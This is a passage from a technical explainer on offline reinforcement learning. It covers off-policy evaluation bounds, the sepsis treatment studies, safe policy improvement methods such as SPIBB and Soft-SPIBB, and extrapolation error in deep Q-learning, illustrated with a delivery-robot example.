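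None of the checks can detect hidden confounding. In the example where the remote operator picks "fast" only on empty streets, policy A would still have a mean weight of about 1 and an effective sample size of about 3,490, but its estimated value would be too high because A would also drive fast in crowds. To reduce this problem, *Reinforcement learning model for optimizing dexmedetomidine dosing to prevent delirium*, a study of a sedative, includes age, sex, mechanical ventilation and other possible confounders in its model of the clinicians' choices. This helps only with recorded confounders. *Proximal Reinforcement Learning* (2021) develops estimators for data in which part of the state is unobserved and tests them on simulated sepsis trajectories. These estimators need further assumptions about how the recorded variables relate to the hidden ones.

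### A lower bound on the value

When deciding whether a policy is safe, the company may care less about the best estimate of its value than about a bound that the value is unlikely to fall below. *High-Confidence Off-Policy Evaluation* (Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh, 2015) derives such bounds from importance weights. The main obstacle is that a few trips have enormous weights. If rewards cannot be negative, capping each weighted reward at a constant $c$ cannot raise the average, so a lower bound on the capped average is also a lower bound on the policy's value.

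With $Y_i=\min(w_iR_i,c)$, sample variance $s^2$ and a failure probability $\delta$, a simple version of the bound is

$$V^\pi \ge \frac1n\sum_iY_i - \sqrt{\frac{2s^2\ln(2/\delta)}{n}} - \frac{7c\ln(2/\delta)}{3(n-1)}.$$

The cap must not depend on the trips in the formula. A high cap makes the last term large, and a low one discards too much reward. For policy A, a typical log of 10,000 trips without an accident gives a 95 percent lower bound of about 0.945 with $c=20$. With $c=1{,}024$, the largest weight a trip can have, the bound drops to about 0.08.

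A bound of 0.945 allows 5 or 6 accidents per 100 trips, while the same log bounds the baseline's accident rate at about 3 per 10,000. Most of the difference comes from variation in the weights, since the outcomes don't vary. Certifying policy A to within 0.001 with this formula would take more than 10 million trips.

The lower bound holds even without support as long as rewards cannot be negative, because the missing trips could only have added to the value. For policy C the bound is just under 0.60, and it holds in both cities. With rewards of 0 and −1 this argument fails, because the missing trips could have lowered the value. Shifting the rewards before weighting so that none are negative fixes this.

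### The sepsis case

Doctors disagree on how much fluid and how much blood-pressure-raising medication to give patients with sepsis, an infection that causes life-threatening organ failure. In *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (2018), Komorowski, Celi and colleagues presented a system that recommends one of 25 dose combinations every four hours. They built it from 17,083 intensive-care admissions at a Boston hospital and tested it on 79,073 admissions from 128 other US hospitals. On a scale from −100 for death to +100 for survival, the median estimated value was 84.5 for the system's policy and 56.9 for the clinicians'.

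The estimates came from self-normalized weighting with estimated clinician probabilities. The team softened the policy to follow its own recommendation 99 percent of the time and got confidence bounds by bootstrapping, which recomputes an estimate on many random resamples of the data. Out of 500 models, they chose the one with the highest 95 percent lower bound. This method favors models that were lucky on the validation data, so the test at other hospitals was an important safeguard. In another analysis, Komorowski and colleagues kept the recommended policy fixed and tried 500 different estimates of the clinicians' policy. The system's lower bound exceeded the clinicians' upper bound in only 66.4 percent of cases.

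Several of the same researchers also worked on *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings* (Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues, 2018), which tested a policy for the same kind of treatment decision. The test set had 3,855 patients, but on average only 25 of them had received exactly the treatments that the policy recommended. These patients had unusually short records, with an average of 3.7 four-hour intervals compared with 13 in the full data. Even a policy that always chose the physicians' most common action matched only 167 patients. (The effective sample size in this paper is the number of patients with a weight above zero, a more generous count than the formula above.)

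The estimators disagreed badly. Unweighted versions, which divide by the number of patients, gave results many orders of magnitude outside the possible range of −100 to 100. A model-based estimate of about 70 was also implausible because, with discounting, even a policy under which every patient survived would score only about 50 at the usual length of stay. A self-normalized estimator ranked a policy of never giving either treatment above all the others.

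That last result resembles the case of policy C. Physicians almost always treat the sickest patients, so hardly any of the sickest patients in the log are untreated. The weights remove the treated patients, so the self-normalized average mostly covers patients who were well enough to go without treatment. *Unifying cardiovascular modelling with deep reinforcement learning for uncertainty aware control* gives the same explanation for why withholding treatment can get a misleadingly high score.

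Plotting mortality against the difference between the dose given and the dose recommended is simpler but no more reliable. Researchers had found mortality lowest where the two doses agreed, as Komorowski and colleagues did for their system. But Gottesman and colleagues obtained similar curves for a policy that chose at random and for one that never treated anyone. Sicker patients receive higher doses and die more often, which is enough to produce much of the pattern.

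These findings show that a large hospital database may contain very little evidence about a policy that departs from current practice. They don't show that the AI Clinician's recommendations are bad, and the figure of 25 patients comes from a different policy and different test data. Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues conclude in *Guidelines for reinforcement learning in healthcare* (2019) that learning from such records will be most reliable for refining existing treatment. A study of low blood pressure, *An interpretable RL framework for pre-deployment modeling in ICU hypotension management*, supports this. It made recommendations only where clinicians treated similar patients differently, and its effective sample sizes were 705 to 785, compared with 1,000 for current practice.

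### Choosing an estimator

Voloshin and colleagues compared 33 methods in eight simulated environments and found no method that was clearly best. Fitted Q evaluation combined with MAGIC came within 10 percent of the best result in 30 percent of the conditions, and fitted Q evaluation alone did so in 24 percent. MAGIC, which *Data-Efficient Off-Policy Policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning* (2016) introduced, blends weighted corrections for the early part of a trajectory with predictions for the rest. The best method based on weights alone came that close in 5 percent of the conditions. The difference between the policies could matter more than the length of the task. In one comparison, a longer task made estimates 10 times less accurate, while a comparable increase in the difference between the policies made them 100 times less accurate. In a racing game with 1,000 steps, none of the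 regression-type methods convincingly beat the plain average of the logged rewards.

Such comparisons need a simulator in which researchers can run the target policy and observe its true value. *STITCH-OPE* (2025) does this with ten target policies per dataset. It measures the error of each estimate, whether the estimates rank the policies correctly, and how much reward is lost by deploying the policy with the highest estimate. A method can do well on one measure and poorly on another. For example, an estimator that overestimates every policy by the same amount still ranks the best one first, but a company can't use it to judge whether that policy is safe enough.

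With hospital data, nobody knows a policy's true value, and the estimators often disagree. Sun and Tang divided sepsis records into steps of one, two, four or eight hours and evaluated 32 combinations of policy and test data with both self-normalized weighting and fitted Q evaluation. Survival counted as 100 and death as 0, and the clinicians scored 94.09. In 13 of the 32 cases, the two methods disagreed on whether the learned policy was better than the clinicians. The effective sample size ranged from about 2 to 431, out of roughly 2,760 test patients, and one policy scored 96.88 with an effective sample size of 2.19.

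In Sun and Tang's comparison of candidate policies on the validation data, the weighted estimate was close to the maximum of 100 when the effective sample size was small, and fell as that size grew. Choosing the policy with the highest estimate would therefore tend to favor the one with the least evidence. They set a minimum effective sample size before choosing a policy, but picked it by hand and note that no standard threshold exists. The confidence intervals for fitted Q evaluation were much narrower, often only a few tenths of a point wide, but several did not contain the estimate they accompanied.

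Researchers are still studying how to choose an estimator without knowing the true value, for example in *Model Selection for Off-policy Evaluation* (2025) and *Model Selection for Off-Policy Evaluation via Bellman Tournaments* (2026). Some report several estimates instead. The 2026 study that smoothed its clinician probabilities gives four, from a simulated model, fitted Q evaluation, self-normalized weighting and a self-normalized doubly robust method, because their bias and variance differ. Disagreement among the estimates is a warning sign, but agreement can mislead if the methods all miss the same problem. On the robot's log without accidents, all four could give policy C a perfect score of 1, even in the city where 40 percent of its trips would end in an accident.

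## Improving on the baseline with a guarantee

If the delivery company estimates the value of many candidate policies and deploys the one with the highest estimate, it will tend to choose the policy with the least evidence behind it. Safe policy improvement methods instead start from the baseline and change it only as far as the logged data support.

### What the guarantee promises

A new policy is safe if, with probability at least $1-\delta$, its value is at most $\zeta$ below the baseline's. Many policies may meet this requirement, and the learner wants the best of them. Laroche and colleagues write the full problem as

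$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}\left[V_M^\pi \mid D\right] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \Pr\left(V_M^\pi \ge V_M^{\pi_b} - \zeta \mid D\right) \ge 1-\delta,$$

where $M$ is an environment drawn according to how plausible it is given the log $D$.

The baseline always satisfies the constraint, even if the log is empty, so the problem always has a solution. The exponential lower bound of Xiao and colleagues does not apply because it concerns a learner that must come within $\varepsilon$ of the best policy. Here the learner only has to avoid doing much worse than the baseline, which it can do by returning the baseline. However, improvement is not guaranteed, and if the log contains little information, the safe choice may be to keep the baseline.

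### Testing candidates and comparing plausible environments

One approach is to train a policy on part of the log and test it on the rest. Thomas and co-authors introduced such a method, high-confidence policy improvement, in 2015. In the version that Laroche and colleagues tested, the learner trains a new policy and mixes it with the baseline in eleven proportions, from the pure new policy to the pure baseline. It then uses the rest of the log to compute an importance-weighted lower bound on the value of each mixture, and returns the mixture with the highest bound.

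Suppose policy A is the new policy and none of the robot's 10,000 trips had an accident. Even if all the trips served as test data, the lower bound for A would be only about 0.945. A mixture of nine parts baseline and one part A picks "fast" with probability 0.11, so its weights vary much less, and the same formula gives about 0.995. The baseline gets 0.999, the highest of the three. When the log has no accidents, any change from the baseline makes the weights noisier, and the data can't show a benefit.

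This method needs no model of the environment, so it works with any number of states. But the weights can vary so much that the data required grows exponentially with the length of the task. In the tests by Laroche and colleagues, the best compromise between average performance and safety came at a nominal confidence of only 10 percent.

In 2016, Petrik and co-authors proposed comparing the new policy with the baseline in every environment that fits the log. The learner first builds an estimated environment $\hat M$ from the frequencies in the log. It then considers the set $\Xi$ of all environments whose transition probabilities and rewards lie within an error bound of the estimate. The bound for a state-action pair shrinks as the log contains more examples of it, and with high probability the set includes the true environment. The learner looks for the policy that solves

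$$\max_\pi\; \min_{M\in\Xi}\left(V_M^\pi - V_M^{\pi_b}\right).$$

Both policies face the same environment, and bounding their values separately can hide an improvement. Suppose every trip crosses a bridge, and the log is consistent with any accident risk there from 0 to 10 percent. Suppose the baseline also has an accident elsewhere on one trip in 100, and the new policy avoids those accidents. The baseline's value is then between 0.89 and 0.99, and the new policy's is between 0.90 and 1. If we compared the new policy's worst case with the baseline's best case, we would reject the new policy, although it is better by about 0.01 whatever the risk on the bridge.

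Petrik and co-authors proved that this problem is NP-hard, which means that no known algorithm solves every case efficiently. Their approximate algorithm assumes no error in the transition probabilities under the baseline. It also needs a safety test, which failed consistently when Laroche and colleagues tried it. A simpler method from the same work, the reward-adjusted Markov decision process, subtracts a penalty from the reward of each state-action pair and then plans as usual. In Laroche and colleagues' version, the penalty is $\kappa/\sqrt{N(s,a)}$, where $N(s,a)$ is the number of times the pair appears in the log and the user chooses $\kappa$.

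### Copying the baseline where data are scarce

Safe policy improvement with baseline bootstrapping, or SPIBB, replaces the search over environments with a simple rule. The user sets a threshold $N_\wedge$. Wherever a state-action pair appears in the log fewer times than that, the new policy has to copy the baseline's probability:

$$\pi(a\mid s) = \pi_b(a\mid s) \quad\text{if } N(s,a) < N_\wedge.$$

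The learner can redistribute the remaining probability among the common actions. It starts with the baseline and computes the current policy's Q-function in the estimated environment. In each state, it then gives all of this remaining probability to the common action with the highest estimated value. It repeats these two steps until the policy stops changing. Laroche and colleagues proved that the result is the best policy in the estimated environment among policies that obey the copying rule.

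Here is one state with four actions and a threshold of 10. The counts are invented to illustrate the rule, and real counts would follow the baseline's probabilities more closely.

| Action | Baseline | Count | Estimated value | Strict SPIBB | Relaxed SPIBB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 3 | 1 | 0.1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.4 | 120 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.3 | 45 | 3 | 0.7 | 0.8 |
| 4 | 0.2 | 8 | 4 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

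Actions 1 and 4 are rare, so the strict version keeps their probabilities at 0.1 and 0.2. The remaining probability, $0.4+0.3=0.7$, all goes to action 3, which has a higher estimated value than action 2. The average estimated value in this state rises from 2.6 to 3.0. Without the rule, a learner would always take action 4, whose estimated value of 4 is based on eight examples.

The relaxed version may lower the probability of a rare action but not raise it. It goes through the actions from the highest estimated value to the lowest. Action 4 gets its baseline probability of 0.2. Action 3 is common, so it gets the remaining 0.8, and the average estimated value becomes 3.2. The relaxed version has no safety guarantee. Action 1 has only three examples, so its estimated value may be too low, and the policy would then drop an action that the baseline was right to use.

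For the robot, neither version can pick "override", because its count and its baseline probability are both zero. SPIBB therefore never leaves the baseline's support. It also rules out policy B if the state is the record of earlier choices. After three "fast" choices from the start, only about ten trips remain, of which roughly nine continue with "normal" and one with "fast". Both counts are below a threshold of 10, so the robot would go back to the baseline's probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1.

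The guarantee covers only the total reward. The company's reward ignores speed, so SPIBB could at best make the robot safer. If the company added a bonus for quick deliveries, a new policy could cause more accidents and still count as safe, as long as the bonus made up for them.

### The theorem and its proof

Let $S$ be the number of states, $A$ the number of actions and $V_{\max}$ a bound on the size of the total reward. Laroche and colleagues proved that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the strict version produces a safe improvement with the margin

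$$\zeta = \frac{4V_{\max}}{1-\gamma}\sqrt{\frac{2}{N_\wedge}\ln\frac{2SA\,2^S}{\delta}} \;-\; \left(V_{\hat M}^{\pi} - V_{\hat M}^{\pi_b}\right).$$

The last bracket is the improvement that the estimated environment predicts. It cannot be negative because the learner's search includes the baseline policy.

The new policy still takes rare actions, and the log doesn't show their effects precisely. The proof gets around this by considering only the moments when the policy takes a common action. Whatever happens until the next such moment, while the policy copies the baseline on rare actions, counts as part of the common action's outcome. The baseline produced the log, so the log contains a fair sample of these outcomes, with at least $N_\wedge$ examples for each action that the learner is free to choose. A standard inequality then limits the error in the estimated outcomes to

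$$\epsilon = \sqrt{\frac{2}{N_\wedge}\ln\frac{2SA\,2^S}{\delta}}.$$

The logarithm is there because the limit has to hold for all $SA$ pairs and all $2^S$ sets of possible next states at once.

These errors build up over the effective horizon, $1/(1-\gamma)$, so the estimated value of any policy that obeys the copying rule is off by at most $2\epsilon V_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$. The same bound applies to the baseline, which also obeys the rule. A comparison of the two can overestimate the new policy and underestimate the baseline, and adding the two errors gives the factor of 4.

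An earlier theorem by Petrik and co-authors leads to a similar guarantee without any copying, but only if every pair in the environment appears at least this many times:

$$N_\wedge = \frac{8V_{\max}^2}{\zeta^2(1-\gamma)^2}\ln\frac{2SA\,2^S}{\delta}.$$

For 25 states, 4 actions, $\gamma=0.95$, $V_{\max}=1$, $\zeta=0.1$ and $\delta=0.05$, the formula requires about 8.2 million visits to each state-action pair. The margin in the SPIBB theorem is twice as large for the same number of visits, so reaching the same $\zeta$ takes four times as many, or about 32.8 million, before subtracting any predicted improvement. But SPIBB needs that many visits only for the pairs where it changes the policy.

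Laroche and colleagues used thresholds such as 5, 10 and 20 in their experiments on problems of this size. With a threshold of 10, the first term of the theorem's margin is about 181, in a problem where no policy can be worth more than 1. The theorem therefore gives no useful guarantee at such thresholds, and the evidence that they are safe comes from simulations.

### What the simulations found

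The first test used a five-by-five grid. The program starts in one corner and earns a reward of 1 for reaching the opposite one. A move goes in the intended direction 75 percent of the time, backward 5 percent, and to each side 10 percent. The baseline has a value of 0.4 and the best policy 0.6. Laroche and colleagues generated a log, trained each method on it and measured the value of the resulting policies, repeating this 100,000 times. They reported the average over all runs and the average over the worst 1 percent, which is the better measure of safety.

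Ordinary batch learning, which finds the best policy in the estimated environment, improved on the baseline on average. But it fairly often produced very bad policies, sometimes even from large logs, because one or two lucky examples could make a rare action look better than it was. With a suitable threshold, relaxed SPIBB stayed above the baseline even in the worst 1 percent of runs. The strict version did slightly worse, and it fell a little below the baseline when the threshold was low and the log had only ten trajectories.

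The reward-adjusted method matched relaxed SPIBB on average, but only for a narrow range of penalties. At $\kappa=0.003$ it worked well, although some small logs still led to very bad policies. At 0.002 or below it behaved much like ordinary batch learning, and at 0.004 or above its policies avoided the goal. A method that planned for the worst plausible environment, without measuring its policy against the baseline, produced policies that stayed in the middle of the grid, where the log had the most data, and ignored the goal.

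The proof of the SPIBB theorem requires a log from the baseline. To test whether this matters in practice, Laroche and colleagues replaced the logs with data from a policy that chose all actions with equal probability, while SPIBB still copied the original baseline. Both versions of SPIBB still beat the other methods, but they were not completely safe with thresholds of 10 or less and at most 20 trajectories. The relaxed version lost its advantage over the strict one because it benefits when the logged actions are better than average, and random actions are not. Ordinary batch learning became safe with 100 or more trajectories. These results suggest that SPIBB can tolerate data from another policy if the log still covers the baseline's usual trajectories, although the theorem still doesn't apply to such data.

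Laroche and colleagues then generated random environments with 50 states and 4 actions, along with baselines of different quality. When the baseline was only slightly better than random choice, ordinary batch learning and the reward-adjusted method did best, even in the worst runs, and SPIBB was too cautious on small logs. When the baseline was 90 percent of the way from random choice to the best policy, only the SPIBB methods were safe in the worst 1 percent of runs. Laroche and colleagues still counted a policy as safe if it fell below the baseline by half the gap between the baseline and the best policy, which is a twentieth of the gap between random choice and the best policy. SPIBB's caution is therefore most useful when the baseline is already good.

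The last test was a simulated helicopter, whose position and velocity can take any value within a range. Exact counts are useless in such a task, because no state occurs twice. Laroche and colleagues used a pseudo-count, in which each logged example of the same action adds a number between 0 and 1, depending on how close its state is. They combined this with a deep Q-network (DQN), a neural network that learns to predict Q-values. For a logged step with reward $r$ and next state $s'$, the network in SPIBB-DQN learns to predict

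$$r + \gamma\sum_{a'\,\text{rare}}\pi_b(a'\mid s')\,\hat Q(s',a') + \gamma\Bigg(\sum_{a'\,\text{common}}\pi_b(a'\mid s')\Bigg)\max_{a'\,\text{common}}\hat Q(s',a').$$

This is the fitted Q-iteration target with the copying rule built in. Only the common actions enter the maximum, so overestimating a rare action's value can't raise its probability above the baseline's.

A flight earned up to 10 for ending near the target and −1 for going too fast. From 10,000 logged steps, an ordinary DQN averaged about −0.5, far below the baseline, and its worst 10 percent of runs got the lowest possible score. In 300 runs per threshold, SPIBB-DQN beat the baseline on average with thresholds of 1 or more, and also in the worst 10 percent of runs with thresholds of 8 or more. The pseudo-count suits this task because nearby positions and velocities call for similar actions. The distance between two camera images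 would be a poor measure of whether they show similar situations.

Laroche and colleagues could see which thresholds were safe by running the trained policies in a simulator. A company that has only a log can't do this. Higher thresholds made SPIBB more cautious on the grid, so a company in doubt should choose a high one and accept a smaller improvement.

### Soft limits and a corrected proof

The threshold makes an abrupt cut. A pair with 9 examples cannot change at all, and a pair with 10 can change completely. Nadjahi, Laroche and Tachet des Combes (2019), in *Safe Policy Improvement with Soft Baseline Bootstrapping*, replaced the threshold with a budget. Changing an action's probability costs the size of the change times the uncertainty $e(s,a)$ about that action, and the total cost in each state must stay within a limit $\epsilon$:

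$$\sum_a e(s,a)\,\left|\pi(a\mid s)-\pi_b(a\mid s)\right| \le \epsilon.$$

An action's uncertainty is inversely proportional to the square root of its count. In the state with four actions, leaving out a constant factor, the uncertainties are 0.58, 0.09, 0.15 and 0.35. Soft-SPIBB weights each change in probability by the action's uncertainty and limits the total. Moving a probability of 0.1 from action 1 to action 4 adds about 0.093 to this total, while moving 0.4 from action 2 to action 3 adds 0.096. The method can therefore make small changes to rare actions and large changes to common ones.

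Nadjahi and colleagues presented Soft-SPIBB as provably safe under an assumption about how uncertainty grows along a trajectory. The average uncertainty about the next state-action pair must be at most $\kappa$ times the uncertainty about the current one, for some $\kappa < 1/\gamma$. In *Safe Policy Improvement Approaches and their Limitations* (2022), Scholl, Dietrich and colleagues showed that this assumption fails even in very simple environments. If an action leads to one of $n$ states with equal probability, a log with $N$ examples of the action contains only about $N/n$ visits to each next state, so the uncertainty there is about $\sqrt n$ times as large. For any discount factor above 0.71, two next states are enough to break the assumption. They also tested random environments and found no case with a discount factor above 0.6 in which the assumption held for all pairs.

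The robot's log also violates the assumption if the state is the full record of the trip, because each state splits into several later ones with fewer examples each. With no discounting, the assumption requires the average uncertainty to shrink from one choice to the next. In this log it grows by a factor of about 1.26, even without sensor readings.

Scholl and colleagues repaired the guarantee by adding a constraint. For each action in a state, they average the total rewards that followed it in the log. The new policy's choices must score at least as high on these averages as the baseline's. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the loss is then at most $\epsilon G_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$, where $G_{\max}$ is a bound on the total reward. The proof requires the total rewards for each state-action pair to be independent, but totals from overlapping parts of one long trajectory are not.

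In tests by Scholl and colleagues, the corrected method did slightly worse than the original. The best results among the methods that restrict the policy came from another variant without a proof, which limits only increases in the probability of uncertain actions. As with the strict and relaxed versions of SPIBB, the method with the guarantee did not perform best. They also found that lowering the estimated values of uncertain actions tended to give better average results than restricting the policy, but restricting the policy was safer in the worst 1 percent of runs, especially with little data.

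### When nobody knows the baseline's probabilities

SPIBB has to know the baseline's probabilities in order to copy them, and hospital records don't contain them. In *Safe Policy Improvement with an Estimated Baseline Policy* (2020), Simão, Laroche and Tachet des Combes estimated the baseline from the log, as the share of visits to a state on which it took each action. The guarantee then has a wider margin,

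$$\hat\zeta = \zeta + \frac{2R_{\max}}{1-\gamma}\sqrt{\frac{3SA+4\ln(1/\delta')}{2n}},$$

and the permitted failure probability rises from $\delta$ to $\delta+2\delta'$. Here $n$ is the number of trajectories and $R_{\max}$ the largest possible reward for one step. The number of steps doesn't appear, because the steps within a trajectory depend on one another.

With 25 states, 4 actions, $\gamma=0.95$, $R_{\max}=1$ and $\delta'=0.05$, a log of 10,000 trajectories adds about 5 to the margin. Reducing this to 0.1 would take about 25 million. A higher threshold doesn't help, since the extra term depends on how accurately the baseline can be estimated from the log. Some such term is unavoidable, because an unknown policy can't be copied from an empty log. The proof also treats the estimated baseline as if it had produced the log, with only an informal argument that the link between the estimate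 and the log cannot increase the error.

The experiments were much more encouraging. In random environments with finitely many states, SPIBB did slightly better on average with an estimated baseline than with the true one. On the helicopter task, Simão and colleagues trained each method on 1,000 logs of each size. The estimated baseline was a neural network that imitated the logged actions, and the true baseline scored 2.27. The table shows the trained policies' average score and the share of them that beat the true baseline.

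| Method | 3,000 steps: share better | Average | 10,000 steps: share better | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPIBB, true baseline | 92.8% | 2.85 | 99.2% | 3.34 |
| SPIBB, estimated baseline | 58.2% | 2.29 | 97.3% | 2.97 |
| Soft-SPIBB, true baseline | 99.0% | 2.99 | 100.0% | 3.54 |
| Soft-SPIBB, estimated baseline | 76.0% | 2.48 | 99.6% | 3.30 |
| Reward-adjusted method | 0.6% | 0.37 | 87.6% | 3.16 |
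| DQN without safeguards | 0.1% | −0.77 | 7.6% | 0.25 |

The imitating network alone scored 1.47 with the smaller logs and 1.88 with the larger ones, so SPIBB improved a good deal on the policy it was copying. But with 3,000 steps, SPIBB failed to beat the true baseline in about 42 percent of runs, so the company couldn't rely on it when the log was small and the baseline unknown.

The decision-point method of Sharma and colleagues does not need the estimate, because it leaves a decision to the clinician when there is too little data about it. This works only if the old decision-maker is still available after deployment. The delivery company could do the same by keeping its existing software on the robot.

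### How much data a useful guarantee needs

Scholl and colleagues also tried settings in which the guarantees would be meaningful. Their test problem, with 25 states and 5 actions, simulates a boat that earns more reward the closer it gets to a waterfall but must start again if it goes over. The baseline's value was 29.5, and they required a guarantee that the new policy's value would be no more than 8 below that. For strict SPIBB at 95 percent confidence, the formula gives a threshold of about 2.1 million examples per state-action pair (the paper gives 1.8 million). They left SPIBB out of the test because at that threshold it would only have copied the baseline.

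With 10,000 logged steps, the corrected version of Soft-SPIBB averaged 29.7 in the worst 1 percent of runs, hardly more than the baseline. With a million steps it averaged 32.1, or 35.4 with a tighter error bound that accounts for the variance of the rewards. The guaranteed value was 21.5 in all these cases, and no run fell below it, which suggests that the guarantee is too loose.

A method that estimates the variance of each Q-value did better with large logs. With 500,000 logged steps, its worst 1 percent of runs averaged 37.7, against a lower bound of 37.2. But this bound assumes that the Q-values are normally distributed, and it ignores the correlations between them. The original version of the method could also choose actions that never appeared in the log. Scholl and colleagues prohibited such actions wherever possible, which improved the results considerably.

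Better proofs can reduce the amount of data needed. The large term in the SPIBB formula is $2^S$, which allows for the possibility that an action might lead to any of the $S$ states. Wienhöft, Suilen and colleagues (2023), in *More for Less*, got rid of it by treating each transition as a series of yes-or-no questions. Did the action lead to the first state? If not, did it lead to the second? Each question has only two answers, so the term $2^S$ shrinks to a constant, although there are more questions to account for. The required count becomes

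$$N_\wedge = \frac{32V_{\max}^2}{\zeta^2(1-\gamma)^2}\ln\frac{8S^2A^2}{\delta}.$$

The series of questions appears only in the proof, so the algorithm stays the same. The number of examples required per pair falls from about 32.8 million to 18.3 million for the problem with 25 states, and from about 100 million to 21 million with 100 states and $\delta=0.1$. A more exact calculation reduces it further, but Wienhöft and colleagues still needed more than 10 million examples per pair, which they call infeasible.

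The tighter formula can still help in practice. Wienhöft and colleagues took an ordinary SPIBB threshold, computed the margin it implies, and used the new bounds to find a lower threshold with the same margin. On the grid, their best version began to improve on the baseline with about half as much data as SPIBB needed.

Knowledge about the environment can also make estimates from the same data more accurate. *Data-Efficient Safe Policy Improvement Using Parametric Structure* (2025) studies environments in which different transition probabilities depend on shared unknown quantities. If the robot's brakes respond late with the same probability on every street, for example, all 100,000 logged choices help estimate that one number. If the probability differs between streets, the shared estimate will be wrong for some of them.

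A guarantee relative to the baseline sets no absolute limit on harm. *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) combines safe improvement with shielding, which blocks actions that are too likely to violate a safety requirement. The log alone does not show whether "override" is harmless, so a shield that has to be safe in both of the example's cities must block it.

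Most of these guarantees apply to problems with few enough states for a program to count. *Deep SPI* (Delgrange, Avalos and Röpke, 2025) develops similar guarantees for neural networks, with a limit on how much each update can change the policy. But the learner collects new data after every update, so the results don't apply to a company that has only a fixed log.

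## Training neural networks and language models on a fixed log

A delivery robot with a camera needs a program, such as a neural network, that can generalize to images it has never seen. The network computes a value for every action in every state, including "override", which the log doesn't contain. Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2018), in *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration*, called the resulting mistakes in these values "extrapolation error".

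### How one overestimate spreads

Suppose an engineer trains a network on the robot's log by fitted Q-iteration. After the first round, the network predicts that from one state at the tenth choice, 98 percent of trips end well after "normal" and 93 percent after "fast". Thousands of logged outcomes support these figures. For "override" it predicts 110 percent, which is impossible, but no logged outcome has corrected it.

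In the second round, the target for the ninth choice is 1.10, the largest of the three predictions. The robot chose "normal" there, an action the log covers well, and the estimate for that action also rises to 1.10. The third round passes the error on to the eighth choice, along with any new overestimate at the ninth. After ten rounds, the error has reached the start of the trip. Decision trees are less prone to this error because they average their targets and can't predict more than the largest target.

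The target can be too high even if the network's errors are not mostly upward. Suppose all three actions have a true value of 0.95, the network estimates "normal" and "fast" exactly, and its errors for "override" are normally distributed around zero with a standard deviation of 0.1. The maximum equals the estimate for "override" when that estimate is too high and 0.95 otherwise, so the target is too high by 0.04 on average. If every round adds an error of the same kind, the estimated value of a whole trip is about 1.35.

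Kumar, Tucker and colleagues (2019), in *Stabilizing Off-Policy Q-Learning via Bootstrapping Error Reduction*, write this as an inequality. If $E_k(s,a)$ is the total error after round $k$ and $u_k(s,a)$ the error that the round itself adds, then

$$E_k(s,a) \le u_k(s,a) + \gamma \max_{a'} \mathbb{E}_{s'}\left[E_{k-1}(s',a')\right].$$

Training reduces $u_k$ only for pairs in the log, but the maximum runs over all actions.

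Fujimoto and colleagues point to two sources of the problem besides missing actions. First, the frequencies of logged transitions differ by chance from the true probabilities. Second, training gives the most weight to situations that are common in the log, which may not be the ones a new policy meets most often. For example, only about 10 of the robot's 100,000 logged choices come right after three "fast" choices at the start of a trip. A large error there barely affects the network's average error, so training does little to remove it, yet policy B passes through that situation on every trip.

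Fujimoto and colleagues proved that if the environment involves no chance and has finitely many states, the log gives the exact value of a policy that uses only logged state-action pairs. In this setting, Q-learning restricted to those pairs finds a policy at least as good as the behavior policy from any logged state. Real streets involve chance, so one logged example of an action isn't enough to know its value.

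### Experiments with passive learners

Fujimoto and colleagues tested how much extrapolation error hurts learning in practice on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot. They used DDPG, a standard method in which one network estimates the value of each action and another learns to choose the action with the highest estimate. One DDPG program collected the data, and a second learned from it without acting.

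The experiments used three kinds of data. The first was everything a program recorded over a million training steps, with a lot of random noise added to its actions for variety. The second was a growing record on which both programs trained at the same time. The third was a million steps by a trained expert.

In all three cases, the passive program did much worse than the one that collected the data. The gap was large in every trial when the two trained side by side. Expert data didn't help either, because the passive program overestimated the values of actions the expert never took and soon switched to them.

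Their remedy, batch-constrained deep Q-learning (BCQ), trains a generative model to propose actions like those in the log. A second network may adjust each proposal slightly, and BCQ then picks the action with the highest estimated value. BCQ amounts to imitation when it has one proposal and no adjustment, and becomes ordinary Q-learning when proposals and adjustments are unlimited. It matched or beat the behavior policy on every task. It also did much better than a noisy expert that acted at random 30 percent of the time, which suggests it can separate good logged actions from bad ones.

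These datasets came from simulated robots, and some mixed many policies. *Benchmarking Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2019) tested algorithms on Atari games, using data from a single behavior policy. The existing algorithms did worse than that policy, and a version of BCQ for discrete actions did best.

In *The Difficulty of Passive Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Ostrovski, Castro and Dabney (2021) trained pairs of deep Q-networks with the same architecture on the same data in the same order. Only one network in each pair, the active one, chose actions. On 57 Atari games, the passive network generally failed to learn well from data that was sufficient for the active one. After 100 million steps, the two networks' highest-valued actions differed in more than 75 percent of the states the active one visited.

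One possible cause of the passive network's poor performance was bootstrapping, training a network on targets computed from its own estimates. To test this, Ostrovski and colleagues gave the passive network the same targets as the active one. This stopped the overestimation, but most of the performance gap remained in all but the easiest games. They concluded that bootstrapping amplifies the failure but does not cause it.

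Another of their experiments is closer to the delivery company's situation. They trained a network, froze its policy, and used it to generate new data. They then continued training an exact copy of the network on that data. In all but the easiest games, the copy's performance collapsed, although it had started out as good as the policy that produced the data. The same happened when they trained it without bootstrapping, by regression on the total rewards that followed each action. The network predicted the values of common actions well but got some rare ones wrong, and choosing the action with the highest estimate led it to those rare actions.

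More training on the same data made the passive network worse. Larger and more varied data helped somewhat, as did more randomness in the active policy. The gap between the two networks shrank considerably when 10 to 20 percent of the data came from the passive network's own actions, and it disappeared at 50 percent, but a company with a fixed log can't collect such data.

Ostrovski and colleagues conjecture that deep reinforcement learning is unstable on almost any fixed data distribution. Their networks had no safeguards against unfamiliar actions, so the experiments show why such safeguards are needed but not how well they work.

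### Staying close to the baseline

One safeguard is to penalize a policy for departing from the baseline's probabilities. The usual measure is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_b) = \sum_a \pi(a\mid s)\ln\frac{\pi(a\mid s)}{\pi_b(a\mid s)}.$$

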